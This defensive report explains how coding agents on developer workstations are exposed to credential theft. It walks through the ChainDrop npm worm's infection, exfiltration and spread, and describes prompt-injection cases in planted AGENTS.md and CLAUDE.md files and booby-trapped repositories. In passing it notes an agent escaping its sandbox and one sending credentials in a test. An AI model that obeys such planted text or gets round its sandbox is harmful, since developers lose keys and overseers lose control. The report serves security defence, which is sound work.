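# Sandboxing AI coding agents against supply-chain attacks and credential theft on a developer workstation

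## What can a coding agent reach on a developer's machine?

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read and edit files and run shell commands to finish a software task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are two examples. Both can run on a developer's workstation, where the developer also keeps source code, logs in to cloud services and publishes software. The workstation therefore holds credentials, which are secrets that prove identity to a service, such as SSH private keys, cloud access keys and publishing tokens. Without a barrier such as a sandbox, a command that the agent runs can read most of them. A sandbox sets limits, enforced from outside the agent, on what a process and every process it starts can read, write and connect to.

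### One request, step by step

A model can only propose commands, and a program around it has to execute them, as OpenAI explains in its account of the shell tool. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex does this. The program assembles a prompt from the developer's request (such as "fix the failing test"), some standing instructions and a list of tools, then sends it to the model. One of the tools is a shell with fields for the command, the working directory and a timeout. If the model requests a shell call, the program starts the command as a process on the local machine, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model replies with an ordinary message instead of a tool call. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

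Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a likely sequence for this request: run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. If the project is in JavaScript, the model starts the first step by outputting `npm test`. npm is a package manager, which downloads the libraries a project depends on, along with the libraries those depend on, and also runs the project's own scripts. The agent program passes the command to a shell, which starts npm. npm then starts the test runner, which loads the test files and any libraries they import. This two-word command may therefore run code written by hundreds of people.

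The model receives text showing which tests failed and on which line. That text omits anything the processes did without printing it. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) built a test case around this gap. They gave an agent a tool described as checking that a patch was well formed. The tool did check the patch, but it also silently deleted a system file of group passwords. The output returned to the model showed only the expected validation result. The agent program can inspect a command before execution, but according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, it cannot monitor or control a subprocess once it is running.

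The agent loop also copies command output, including any credentials in it. If a command prints its environment, every value goes into the next prompt, which is sent to the company that hosts the model. Joos and Pradel assume that the model provider does not misuse what it receives, and under that assumption the prompt is an extra copy but not a theft. Claude Code also writes each tool result to a plaintext file in the developer's home directory so that sessions can resume, which gives a thief another place to look for credentials.

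### Whose rights the command has

By default, a process runs under the user account of the process that started it. The developer starts the agent from a terminal, so the agent runs as the developer. So do the shell, npm, the test runner and every library in the project, however obscure. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can run any command that the developer could.

Each process also inherits a copy of the environment variables of the process that started it, unless something removes them first. These are named values held in memory, such as `GITHUB_TOKEN`. Developers often keep secrets in them because many tools look for them there, so a test runner receives the GitHub token even if it doesn't need it.

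File permissions don't stop a coding agent from reading a developer's credentials if it runs under the developer's account. An SSH private key normally has mode 0600, which lets its owner read and write it and shuts out other ordinary accounts. When a process tries to open the file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) compares the process's user with the file's owner. If they match, the file opens, whichever program is running. This design protects people who share a machine from reading each other's files, but a workstation usually has one person and hundreds of programs. On Linux, for example, Claude Code's own login is stored in a file with mode 0600, which blocks other accounts but not a test script running under the same account. Claude Code asks before its file tools leave the project folder, but a shell command that the developer approves can still write anywhere the account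 can.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote in 1975 that a program should have only the privileges its job requires. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) argues that coding agents invert this principle because they inherit the operator's files, credentials and network access and then read untrusted text. That is fair, though build tools and editor extensions have long inherited the same rights. Those rights have been enough for credential thieves. GitGuardian (2026), a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, analyzed credential-stealing malware from August 2026 and noted that earlier versions had searched only the current user's home directory. The new version also searches other users' directories if it happens to run with elevated privileges, but this adds little on a one-person machine.

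### What there is to steal

*Aegis OS* (2026), a design for a runtime that confines coding agents, lists most of the file locations below as places an attacker would look. The others are standard locations for the tools that use them.

| Credential | Where it usually lies | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| SSH private key | Files in `~/.ssh` | Log in to servers, and push to code repositories, that accept the key |
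| Cloud access key | `~/.aws/credentials`, `~/.config/gcloud`; `~/.kube/config` for Kubernetes clusters | Read stored data, start or delete machines, run up bills |
| Application secret | Environment variables; `.env` files in the project folder | Use the database, payment service or AI service it belongs to |
| Package-publishing token | `~/.npmrc` or an environment variable | Publish malicious versions of the owner's packages |
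| GitHub token | `~/.config/gh/hosts.yml` or an environment variable | Read private source code and push changes to it |
| Signing key | `~/.gnupg` | Sign commits or releases in the developer's name |
| Browser session | Cookies in the browser's profile folder | Act as the logged-in developer on a website, often without a password or second factor |
| The agent's own login | `~/.codex/auth.json` or the system credential store for Codex; the macOS Keychain, or a file on Linux, for Claude Code | Use the account at its owner's expense |

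Some entries are better protected than others. If an SSH key has a passphrase, a copy of the file is useless by itself, but a helper program often holds the unlocked key in memory and will sign with it for other processes of the same user. System credential stores such as the macOS Keychain encrypt their contents and can require the user's consent before releasing an item. Codex can use such a store, but one of its settings falls back to a plain file when the store is unavailable. OpenAI's *Authentication* advises developers to treat that file like a password because it contains access tokens.

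How long a credential stays valid matters as much as what it opens. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends against using long-term access keys, which have no expiry date, with its command-line tool. People seldom cancel old secrets. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports that more than 64% of the leaked secrets that were valid in 2022 were still valid when the company retested them in January 2026.

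One stolen credential also tends to lead to another. *Shai-Hulud Worm Scans 469 Locations for Credentials* traces how a token from a developer's machine may open private source code, which may contain cloud keys. Stolen publishing tokens spread the damage to other people's machines. In the August 2026 campaign described in Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026), a worm used stolen npm credentials to put a backdoor into all the other packages the victim could publish.

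The best available data on how many secrets a typical machine holds comes from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack in November 2025. GitGuardian analysed the data stolen from 6,943 computers and found 294,842 occurrences of 33,185 distinct secrets. According to The Hacker News' *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), each live secret appeared in an average of eight places on the same machine, including `.env` files, shell history, editor settings and cached tokens. Deleting the obvious copy therefore usually leaves others on the machine.

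GitGuardian reports that 44% of the machines held more than ten secrets. But its breakdown by machine adds up to at least 125,000 secrets, nearly four times the number of distinct ones, so that total must include repeated copies or secrets that several machines shared. Also, 59% of the machines were CI/CD runners, servers that build and test code automatically, which leaves roughly 2,850 personal workstations. The data support the claim that developers' machines commonly hold several usable secrets in many copies, but they don't give a reliable average for a laptop.

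### The threat model

A threat model states what needs protecting, where harm could come from, and which parts of the system are trusted. The assets here are the credentials in the table and the servers, packages and source code they give access to. Joos and Pradel trust the kernel, the installed system tools, the agent program, the model provider and the user. They place little or no trust in text given to the model, third-party tools, scripts already on the machine, and the repository with its dependencies. The attacker in their model may also want to destroy data, take control of the machine or use it against others. Unlike those harms, credential theft remains a threat after the owner has cleaned the machine, because the stolen key works until somebody cancels it.

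A hostile package is one source of harm, and it can do damage without deceiving the model. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches victims through software that they install and trust. The malicious code may run during installation, through an install script that the package manager launches automatically, or later, when a test imports the library.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is called indirect when the text is in content that the model reads for its task, such as a README file, a bug report or a web page. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) argues that agents cannot reliably distinguish the developer's instructions from malicious ones hidden in such content. An attacker who hides instructions this way doesn't need malware, because the agent can run ordinary commands that read a file and upload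 it.

An agent can also do harm with no attacker involved. It might mistakenly write a key into a source file and push the file to a public repository. GitGuardian found leaked secrets in 3.2% of public GitHub commits made with Claude Code's help, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. GitGuardian warns against blaming the gap on the tool alone, because a developer decides what to accept and push. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude has "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task.

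The weakest assumption is that instructions from a trusted user are safe. In February 2026, as part of an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine setup, but its steps included encoding the AWS credentials file and sending it to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The employee was honest and had entered the prompt themselves, so a check on whether the agent was obeying its user would have passed.

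### What a sandbox has to limit

In all of these cases, a process must read the secret, and the same process or another must send it off the machine, which is called exfiltration. A malicious library does both itself, while an agent manipulated by hostile text does both with shell commands. A sandbox can block either step even if no one knows the cause. Engineers at Anthropic point out that a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leave it, whether the culprit is a user, a model or an attacker.

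Restricting only network access or only file access is fragile. According to Anthropic's documentation, a compromised agent could send out SSH keys if its network access is unrestricted, or tamper with system resources to regain network access if its file access is unrestricted. A sandbox therefore restricts writing as well as reading, because a command that can alter a shell startup file can arrange for its own code to run later, outside the sandbox.

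Legitimate work needs the same access as an attack. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) describe a workstation where an agent may run package installations, tests and generated scripts dozens of times a minute. The developer's SSH keys are on the same machine, and the agent needs to reach package registries and documentation sites. Wang and Zheng borrow the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, and concede that a legitimate step often needs all three.

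The two-step account also leaves out some harm. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) notes that an agent on a personal laptop could use the owner's logins as well as read them. A command with a valid cloud key can delete a database through a permitted connection without the key ever leaving the machine. Limiting which files and hosts an agent can reach doesn't limit what it can do with a credential it is allowed to use.

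A coding agent's sandbox does not necessarily block both reading credentials and sending them out. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When a developer turns it on, the list of permitted network domains starts empty, but sandboxed commands can still read nearly the whole computer, including credential files, and there is no built-in list of credentials to withhold. The sandbox also covers only shell commands, so the agent's own file tools and local MCP servers (add-on programs that give the agent more tools) run outside it. According to Bolin, Codex's sandbox similarly covers its built-in shell tool but leaves MCP tools to enforce their own limits.

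## How does a malicious package steal credentials?

A developer who installs one JavaScript package often gets dozens of others, because npm also fetches the package's dependency tree, which is everything it depends on directly or indirectly. For example, ESLint, a popular tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, depends on two small libraries called flat-cache and file-entry-cache. Few ESLint users chose either library, but both run with the developer's permissions.

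The dependency tree changes over time. A project usually accepts a range of versions, such as any release of flat-cache from 6.1.0 up to 7. Package managers record the exact versions they picked in a lockfile and reuse them on the next install. Without a lockfile, or when somebody adds or updates a package, the package manager downloads a recent version that fits the range from the registry, the public server that stores packages. A version published ten minutes ago can be installed on a developer's machine even if the developer has never heard of the package.

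A package's install scripts can run before, during or after the package manager puts the files in place. Some packages need them to compile code for a particular operating system and processor. For most of npm's history, installing a project ran the scripts of every package in its dependency tree without asking the user. According to GitHub (2026), which runs the npm registry, attackers use these scripts because they run sooner than code inside a library, which runs only when a program calls it.

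### The Shai-Hulud worms

GitHub learned of the first Shai-Hulud attack on 14 September 2025. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) describes it as a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. It got into npm through the accounts of maintainers, the people who look after packages and publish new versions. It added a script to their packages that ran after installation and stole several kinds of secrets. GitHub removed more than 500 packages and blocked new uploads that contained the known malware.

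Blocking a known file doesn't stop a rewritten one, and a second version appeared that November. GitGuardian later analysed the secrets stolen in this second attack. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, lists the version's distinctive features. Its script ran before installation instead of after, and it used Bun, a legitimate program for running JavaScript, to execute the main malware. On the servers that build and test code, it also read secrets directly from memory, including some that never appear in a file or a log.

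ChainDrop, the worm of August 2026, has all of these features and several more. Likhith calls it a heavily evolved descendant of the November version, while Microsoft classes it as a variant of "Mini Shai-Hulud", a name that researchers were already using in May. The similarities are in the code, but Integrity360 (2026) says that nobody has confirmed a link to TeamPCP, the suspected group. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found that on 22 May, more than ten weeks before the attack, the operator had registered three domains for the stolen data.

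Known malware can also reappear. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that in September, after a gap of 111 days, the security company Aikido found four new npm releases containing a Shai-Hulud payload that researchers had already documented.

### ChainDrop: getting in

ChainDrop started in the GitHub account of Jared Wray, who maintains the key-value storage library keyv and related caching packages. These packages are near the bottom of a very large number of dependency trees (SANS Internet Storm Center, 2026). Microsoft's evidence points to stolen maintainer credentials, but according to Cycode (2026), nobody has confirmed how the attacker got into the account.

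Likhith reconstructs what happened next from public records. At 09:02 UTC on 4 August, the attacker pushed a change to keyv's main branch that raised the version number in 26 files, as an ordinary release would. The change also included a test asserting that the new install script should be there. The attacker deleted that test 21 minutes later. At 09:35 the project's own release workflow, a sequence of steps that GitHub runs automatically, built keyv 6.0.0 and published it. The attacker didn't need an npm token to publish, and no second person had to approve the change.

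The same method produced ten more malicious releases by 10:28, including new versions of flat-cache and file-entry-cache. npm users download each of those two packages nearly 150 million times a week.

Likhith compared keyv 6.0.0 with the preceding test release and found the compiled library byte-for-byte identical. The package had gained two files and an entry that made npm run one of them before installation. Reading the library's code would therefore not have revealed the problem. Tests of the infected packages' normal functions would also have passed, because the packages still worked.

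### Searching the machine

When a victim installed one of these versions, the script downloaded Bun from its official GitHub page, unless the machine already had it, and used it to start the main malware. On a workstation, the malware then restarted itself as a background process, so stopping the install command would no longer have stopped it. Unit 42 observed that the installation finished with no errors or warnings.

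The malware copied every environment variable and looked for most of the credentials a workstation holds, as well as cryptocurrency wallets. Likhith notes that this generation also searched for AI tool logins, including those for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

A Shai-Hulud variant now searches 469 locations for credentials, up from 189 in earlier variants, according to *The Hacker News*' September article *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026). The figure comes from GitGuardian's analysis of the keyv attack in early August, so the variant appears to be ChainDrop itself, not a successor. Likhith counted only about 140 paths, though the two companies may have counted differently. The exact number matters little to a defender, because either list is too long for a developer to protect by moving a few files.

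According to Microsoft, the malware used the credentials it found to log in to AWS, Kubernetes and HashiCorp Vault, a system for storing secrets, and then requested whatever else those credentials allowed it to read. In AWS, it tried 16 regions. A company that keeps its database passwords in a secret store rather than on developers' laptops could still have them stolen if a laptop held a key to the store.

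### Sending the secrets out

The malware encrypted the data it had collected and sent it to a domain the attacker controlled. Only the attacker has the decryption key, so a victim can tell from recorded network traffic that data left the machine and roughly how much, as Unit 42 points out, but not which secrets it contained. The victim has to assume that everything the malware could reach was stolen.

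Blocking the domain was a temporary remedy because the malware looked up the current address in an Ethereum blockchain record that the operator could edit, rather than containing a fixed one. Unit 42 saw the operator edit the record on the day of the attack. The operator registered the replacement domain at 15:15 UTC, and Unit 42 recorded the first connection to it less than an hour later.

If the domain failed, the malware could instead use a stolen GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's account and upload the encrypted data there. Unit 42 found 453 repositories matching this pattern across five accounts. These uploads are hard to flag as suspicious because developers routinely connect to GitHub.

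Likhith ran keyv 6.0.0 on a test server and watched its connections. It contacted the attacker's domain, GitHub and public Ethereum services, so a list of known bad hosts would have blocked almost nothing. Likhith argues that an allowlist would have stopped the attack at the first step by preventing the download of Bun. A strict allowlist would, but this defense fails if the list permits downloads from GitHub or if Bun is already installed, which is increasingly common.

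### Spreading to other packages

The malware used stolen npm tokens to spread through its victims' packages. According to Microsoft, it checked whether each token could publish packages, and whether it could do so without two-factor authentication, the confirmation a person normally gives with a phone or security key. It then listed every package the token's owner could publish, downloaded the latest version of each, added itself, raised the version number slightly and published the result. Version ranges usually accept such a small increase, so other projects could install the new release without anyone choosing to.

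The first package of this second wave appeared at 09:38, three minutes after keyv 6.0.0. By 13:20 the worm had reached 433 packages beyond the original 11. The new packages belonged to companies with no connection to keyv's maintainer, including ServiceTitan, Qlik, Deliveroo and Picsart. The worm published each release with the victim's own credentials, so it appeared on npm as a known publisher's update to a known package.

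### Staying in editor and agent settings

ChainDrop could also spread without npm. It used stolen GitHub tokens to add settings files for Claude Code and Visual Studio Code to repositories that the victim could change. Both programs have a feature that runs a command when a developer opens a project or starts a session, and the files used it to launch the malware. Opening the project could therefore infect a colleague who had never installed an infected package. Some of these changes appeared under the name "claude", which made them look like the work of a coding agent.

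Likhith says that opening the poisoned keyv project in either Visual Studio Code or Claude Code would run the malware. But Unit 42 found that only the Visual Studio Code route reached the main malware in its sample, because the Claude Code route looked for a file that the worm had not put there. Likhith's inventory of the planted files fits that explanation, so the Claude Code route probably failed in this version. An attacker could easily fix it, and developers seldom inspect these files.

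The two analyses differ in a similar way on a component that watches the stolen GitHub token and can run destructive code when the victim cancels the token. Likhith describes the worm installing this component, while Unit 42 found it in its sample but found nothing that started it. Neither analysis covers every copy of the worm, so it matters whether the victim removes the component before cancelling the token.

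### How many packages and how many victims?

Press reports gave very different sizes for the attack, mostly because they confused packages with versions. One package can have many infected versions, each released separately. Likhith counted 444 packages and 2,212 malicious versions. Wiz's *keyv and cacheable npm package hijacked in supply chain attack* (2026) also reports over 400 distinct packages.

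IT Pro cites Aikido's count of 444 packages and 1,381 versions. TechRadar's headline, *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, evidently gives the number of versions as the number of packages. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) correctly refers to over 1,300 package versions. The highest count, 2,251 versions, comes from the security company Socket, as reported by Integrity360. Chainguard's *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives a range from roughly 400 to over 2,200 "packages and artifacts", which mixes package counts with version counts. The figure to use is about 440 packages.

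The reason for the roughly five versions per package is less certain. Likhith says the worm republished many old versions of the same package, and SecurityWeek repeats this. Microsoft's analysis of the code describes the worm only taking the latest version and increasing its number. Several infected machines publishing the same package one after another could also produce multiple versions, though neither source says this happened.

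None of these numbers is a count of victims. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the usual traffic of the affected packages, nearly all of it from clean versions. There is direct evidence of far fewer cases. Unit 42 detected the worm running in 10 environments. StepSecurity searched about 44,000 public runs of automated build jobs and found 15 that had contacted the attacker's domain. Five of them were its own tests, and the other ten belonged to Backstage, an open-source developer portal. Each company sees only its own customers and users, so the true total must be higher, but no one has published a reliable estimate.

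The Backstage case also shows a limit of lockfiles. The attack never changed the project's lockfile, but the project's tests created a new application each time and installed the newest versions of all its dependencies, outside the lockfile. Likhith found no evidence that Backstage lost credentials, because the jobs had access only to a GitHub token that expired when they finished. A developer who starts a new project on a workstation does the same kind of fresh installation, usually with longer-lived credentials on the machine.

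### Why valid signatures did not prevent it

The first 11 malicious releases carried valid provenance signatures. A provenance signature is a signed record of a package's source repository, exact code version and build workflow. It lets users check that the package came from the project's public code.

That check works against malicious versions published outside a project's usual release workflow. In March 2026 an attacker used a stolen npm token to publish malicious versions of axios, another widely used package, by hand. Those versions lacked the usual provenance, which Likhith calls the clearest sign that something was wrong. In ChainDrop the attacker changed the source code first and let the real workflow build it. The signature on keyv 6.0.0 correctly named the keyv repository, its release workflow and the attacker's change, but it didn't show whether Jared Wray had agreed to that change.

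ChainDrop also shows a drawback of trusted publishing, a related measure that GitHub has promoted since the first Shai-Hulud attack. With trusted publishing, npm accepts releases from an approved workflow, which proves its identity with a credential that lasts for minutes. The maintainer no longer has to store a publishing token that malware could steal. This would have left the worm far fewer tokens to steal, and its second wave depended largely on stolen tokens. But trusted publishing also meant that anyone who controlled the GitHub repository could publish keyv. Robert (2026) objects that trusted publishing concentrates risk in a few large build platforms, and keyv is a fair example of this.

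Both measures are still useful. According to Microsoft, many second-wave releases had no matching change in the project's public code, so comparing the package with its source could expose them. Provenance also led investigators directly to the change that had poisoned keyv. It is evidence of where a package came from, but a user needs other evidence that the package is safe.

The keyv release went out without a person approving it. Since May 2026, npm has offered staged publishing, which holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. This would probably have stopped an attacker who controlled only Wray's GitHub account. However, InfoQ (2026) observes that staged and trusted publishing remain optional and unevenly adopted, while the moderate protections are arriving automatically.

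The same approach worked again two months later, in October 2026, when an attacker used a maintainer's name to push malicious files to the main branch of a project at Tensorlake, a company whose products include cloud sandboxes. About a day after the first of these changes, the project's workflow published version 0.5.144 of the tensorlake package, which contained a ChainDrop variant. According to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026), published on 8 October, the variant sought data from messaging apps and the configuration files of five AI coding tools, as well as the usual cloud keys and tokens. It came with a separate program for extracting data from browsers and, like ChainDrop, relied on an install script.

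### What npm and pnpm have changed

Developers can control what their own package manager runs, even though they can't control how other people publish packages. The two main changes are to leave install scripts off and to wait before accepting a new release. pnpm, an alternative to npm that uses the same registry, was the first to adopt both.

| Package manager | Install scripts of dependencies | Waiting period for new releases |
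|---|---|---|
| pnpm 10 (January 2025) | Off unless the project allows them | Optional, added during version 10 |
| pnpm 11 (April 2026) | Off unless the project allows them | One day by default, with exceptions |
| npm 12 (July 2026) | Off unless the project allows them | Optional |

Gooding (2025) reports in *pnpm 10.0.0 Blocks Lifecycle Scripts by Default* that pnpm's decision to block these scripts started a debate about compatibility, because some packages don't work until their scripts have run. pnpm (2025) now lets a project list the packages whose scripts it trusts, down to a specific version. npm began blocking scripts by default eighteen months after pnpm did. By Robert's count, it had run them automatically for sixteen years. GitHub (2026) describes a similar list for npm, in which a developer approves or refuses each package, and the whole team can share the list. npm 12 also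 refuses to install packages directly from a Git repository or a web address unless the user permits them.

This blocks the method that ChainDrop and Tensorlake used. Likhith notes that if the package manager ignores the install script, the malicious files stay on the disk without running. Unit 42 also found a dormant routine in ChainDrop, meant for one particular project, that would have added a dependency from a Git repository instead of an install script. npm 12's extra rule about Git repositories would block that dependency by default.

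ChainDrop struck 27 days after npm 12 came out and still spread to hundreds of packages through install scripts. Evidently many machines were running an older npm or had scripts switched on. Microsoft's first recommendation was to upgrade to npm 12. The Tensorlake attacker also used an install script in October, which suggests that enough machines were still exposed to make it worthwhile.

Malicious code can still run on an upgraded machine. If an attacker takes over a trusted package, its script can run unless the approval covers only a known version. npm 12 blocks the scripts of dependencies but not those of the project itself, so installing a malicious project after downloading it can still trigger one. According to the release notes *npm pnpm 10.2.0*, a package that a developer runs directly with `pnpm dlx`, without adding it to a project, may also run its install scripts by default.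 Package manager protections also don't apply when an editor acts on a malicious settings file.

The largest gap is malware in the library's own code. In September 2026 the security company Checkmarx described indexed-btree, a malicious imitation of sorted-btree, a package that keeps data in order. The imitation had no install script. Its malware was inside the function that adds an item to the collection, and started when a program called that function. It collected details about the machine, downloaded further code and deleted its own traces. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) reports millions of downloads and possible earnings of 109 ether, worth about €231,000. The earnings suggest that the attacker was after cryptocurrency, but code that starts in this way could read an SSH key just as easily.

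Checkmarx sees indexed-btree as a response to npm 12. That is plausible at best, because the package first appeared on 18 June, three weeks before npm 12, although GitHub announced the change that same month. Whatever the motive, blocking an install script may protect a developer only briefly, because someone who installs a package usually means to use it, and running the project's tests may be enough to load it.

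Waiting before installing a new release helps with some of this, since it applies to malicious code anywhere in the package, but it relies on others to find the malware first. pnpm justifies its setting by saying that most such attacks are discovered quickly and the malicious versions are removed within an hour. keyv 6.0.0 stayed available for about 100 minutes. Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026) found that npm was still offering eight of the 11 original malicious releases as the latest version at 11:16, and that two second-wave packages were still available at 18:10. A one-day wait would still have allowed time for public warnings about all of them. Detection also doesn't depend on early victims, as StepSecurity's automated scanner flagged the releases within minutes. Likhith recommends waiting three to seven days.

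pnpm 11's default is weaker than it sounds. Kochan, in *pnpm 11.0*, states that pnpm won't select a version less than a day old. But according to the notes for *npm pnpm 11.1.3*, if pnpm does end up with one, as can happen when no older version fits, the default mode adds it to a list of exceptions, prints a message and installs it. A user who sets the waiting period explicitly gets a strict mode, which asks for approval or, on a build server, stops. Typing in the same one-day value that pnpm already uses therefore makes the protection stronger. npm has had a similar setting since February 2026 but leaves it off.

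Strictly enforcing a minimum release age can make installs fail. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* (2026) describes failures caused by caniuse-lite, an indirect dependency with a new version almost every day, so there was always a release too recent to accept. A delay can also hold back security fixes, so tools make exceptions for them. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's dependencies, now waits three days before proposing ordinary updates but proposes security fixes at once.

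The indexed-btree package had been on npm for 96 days when the report about it appeared, so no practical waiting period would have helped much. If the malicious code was there from the start, a developer who waited a week would still have installed it, even with install scripts off and every setting as recommended.

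## What does a coding agent add to the risk?

ChainDrop would have stolen the same keys from a developer who typed the install command by hand. Developers were copying commands from strangers' README files long before they had coding agents, so most of the danger predates them. An agent adds to the risk because it acts on text it reads, often chooses which packages to install, and has its own plugins and settings files. Malware already on the machine can also start the agent and give it instructions.

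### Text that works like a program

Many projects contain an AGENTS.md file, where developers write instructions for coding agents, such as how to run the tests. Codex reads it before doing any work, and Claude Code's equivalent is CLAUDE.md. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes an AGENTS.md that no one at the affected company remembered creating. Forever sells software that monitors coding agents, and this software had stopped an agent on a customer's machine from installing function-color, a known malicious npm package. The researchers traced the instruction to install it to a file in the Downloads folder.

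The 13 KB file resembled a dull set of engineering guidelines, with the harmful part near the end. The padding helped because Codex refuses a short request to install the package, according to Markovic (2026) in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*.

*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes a file that contained instructions for Codex to register a "project tools" program in its own settings. Codex would then start the program at every launch, and the program would install the package through a macOS service that starts programs on request. The file also contained an instruction to open a second Codex session with approvals and the sandbox switched off.

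Codex's settings apply to the whole machine, so the attacker's command would also run in later sessions, whatever project the developer had open. The settings file is a handoff file, which means that a process inside a sandbox can write it and a program outside later acts on it. The macOS service's program runs outside the agent's sandbox because the operating system's launcher starts it, not the agent. The second session would be harmless only if it inherited the first one's limits.

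In Forever's tests of the file, Codex ran the named program in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. The figure therefore measures how often Codex followed the file, but gives little indication of what a victim would have lost. That loss is uncertain because the planted file relied on a macOS service, while the security company Checkmarx, as David notes, describes function-color as part of a campaign against Windows machines.

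The researchers wrote their own file for Claude Code and found Claude much harder to fool. Their CLAUDE.md contained instructions for a small settings change, presented as the address of a company's internal gateway. The change would redirect Claude Code's requests, each carrying the user's login token, to a server the attacker controlled. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses a suspicious one, but Markovic reports that the change went through in about half of the tests. The two rates don't rank the agents precisely, since the files contained different instructions. Either rate would be high enough for an attacker who can plant the file on many machines.

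Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's Downloads folder. Forever showed that a web page could have put it there, because a page can start a download without a click and choose the file's name. According to David, the news site BleepingComputer tried Forever's demonstration page and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such a file by default and show a notification, while Brave asks first. For the attack to work, the developer must then start an agent in that folder. Codex must also trust the folder, which it does once the user has worked there.

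Forever Security found that about half of its customers, which are companies, run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. Another passage in the same account says only that half of these companies had employees using such assistants at all. One employee may be enough for a company to count, so neither figure gives the share of developers at risk.

Forever also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. That may go too far, because an agent could decline to treat Downloads as a project folder and protect its own settings from the commands it runs.

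The planted file openly contained instructions, but Hall and Engelbrecht, who work with 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty program for generative AI, got a similar result from a repository in which every file looked routine (*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, 2026). In their demonstration, a developer asks Claude Code to get a freshly downloaded project running. The agent installs the requirements and runs the program, which stops with an error naming a setup command that must run first. The agent runs that command, which starts a script that fetches a value from the attacker's entry in DNS, the internet's directory of domain names, and executes that value.

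The attacker then has a live command line under the developer's account and can read every key in the environment. The developer sees two lines of output, one for the start of setup and one for its end. The attacker can change the fetched command at any time without editing the repository.

A human reviewer could catch this attack, although Hall and Engelbrecht write that no scanner or reviewer would. The harmful command is not in the repository, but the script that downloads and runs it is, and reviewers know that pattern as a warning sign. Someone has to open the script to see it, though, and the agent ran it as a routine way to clear an error. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show what a setup command will run, including anything it fetches. That would help, although a server can return one text for inspection and another a minute later. They report only one working demonstration, so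 the success rate is unknown.

### Packages that nobody has published

A developer who asks for a feature often leaves the choice of library to the agent. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) counts package recommendations among the untrusted content that agents act on with little or no review. Language models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist but has a plausible name. An attacker can register that name on npm or on PyPI, the Python registry, and wait for installations, which security researchers call slopsquatting.

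The best-known measurement of how often models invent package names is in *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025). The researchers had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked every package the samples referred to. Almost 20% of the references were to packages that didn't exist, and these included about 205,000 different invented names. The average rate of invented packages was about 5% for commercial models and nearly 22% for open ones.

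Those rates are out of date. They come from models of the GPT-4 and CodeLlama generation, which wrote code without running it. A current agent can search the registry, and when it tries to install a package that doesn't exist, the installation fails and it looks for another. But if an attacker has registered the invented name, the installation succeeds and the agent sees no error.

The study also found that models often repeat the names they invent, and this finding is likely to matter for longer. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back every time. Unlike people's typing mistakes, which are scattered, a model's mistakes recur when different users ask similar questions. An attacker can therefore query a popular model, collect the names it invents and register the most frequent ones.

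Researchers have shown that these invented package names attract installations. Bar Lanyado, then at Lasso Security, found models recommending a nonexistent Python package called huggingface-cli, and uploaded an empty package under that name. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and an Alibaba project recommended it in its installation instructions. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen of Aikido registered react-codeshift on npm, an invented name that combines the names of two real tools. The name had spread through agent instruction files that people copied between repositories. Researchers claimed both names and nobody lost credentials, so these cases show only that such an attack is possible.

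### The agent's own add-ons and settings

On 29 October 2026, a tampered version of the Claude Code extension appeared in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. According to Cursor, it reached at most 5,000 users. Trent (2026), in *The Downloads Folder as an Agent Kill Chain*, reports that the extension planted an SSH backdoor, which lets an outsider log in to the machine remotely, and that the attacker did not need to break into Anthropic's release process. Malicious editor extensions are older than coding agents, but the agent gave this one a name developers would trust and gave them a reason to install it. A sandbox around the agent's shell commands would not have contained the extension, because extensions run as part of the editor.

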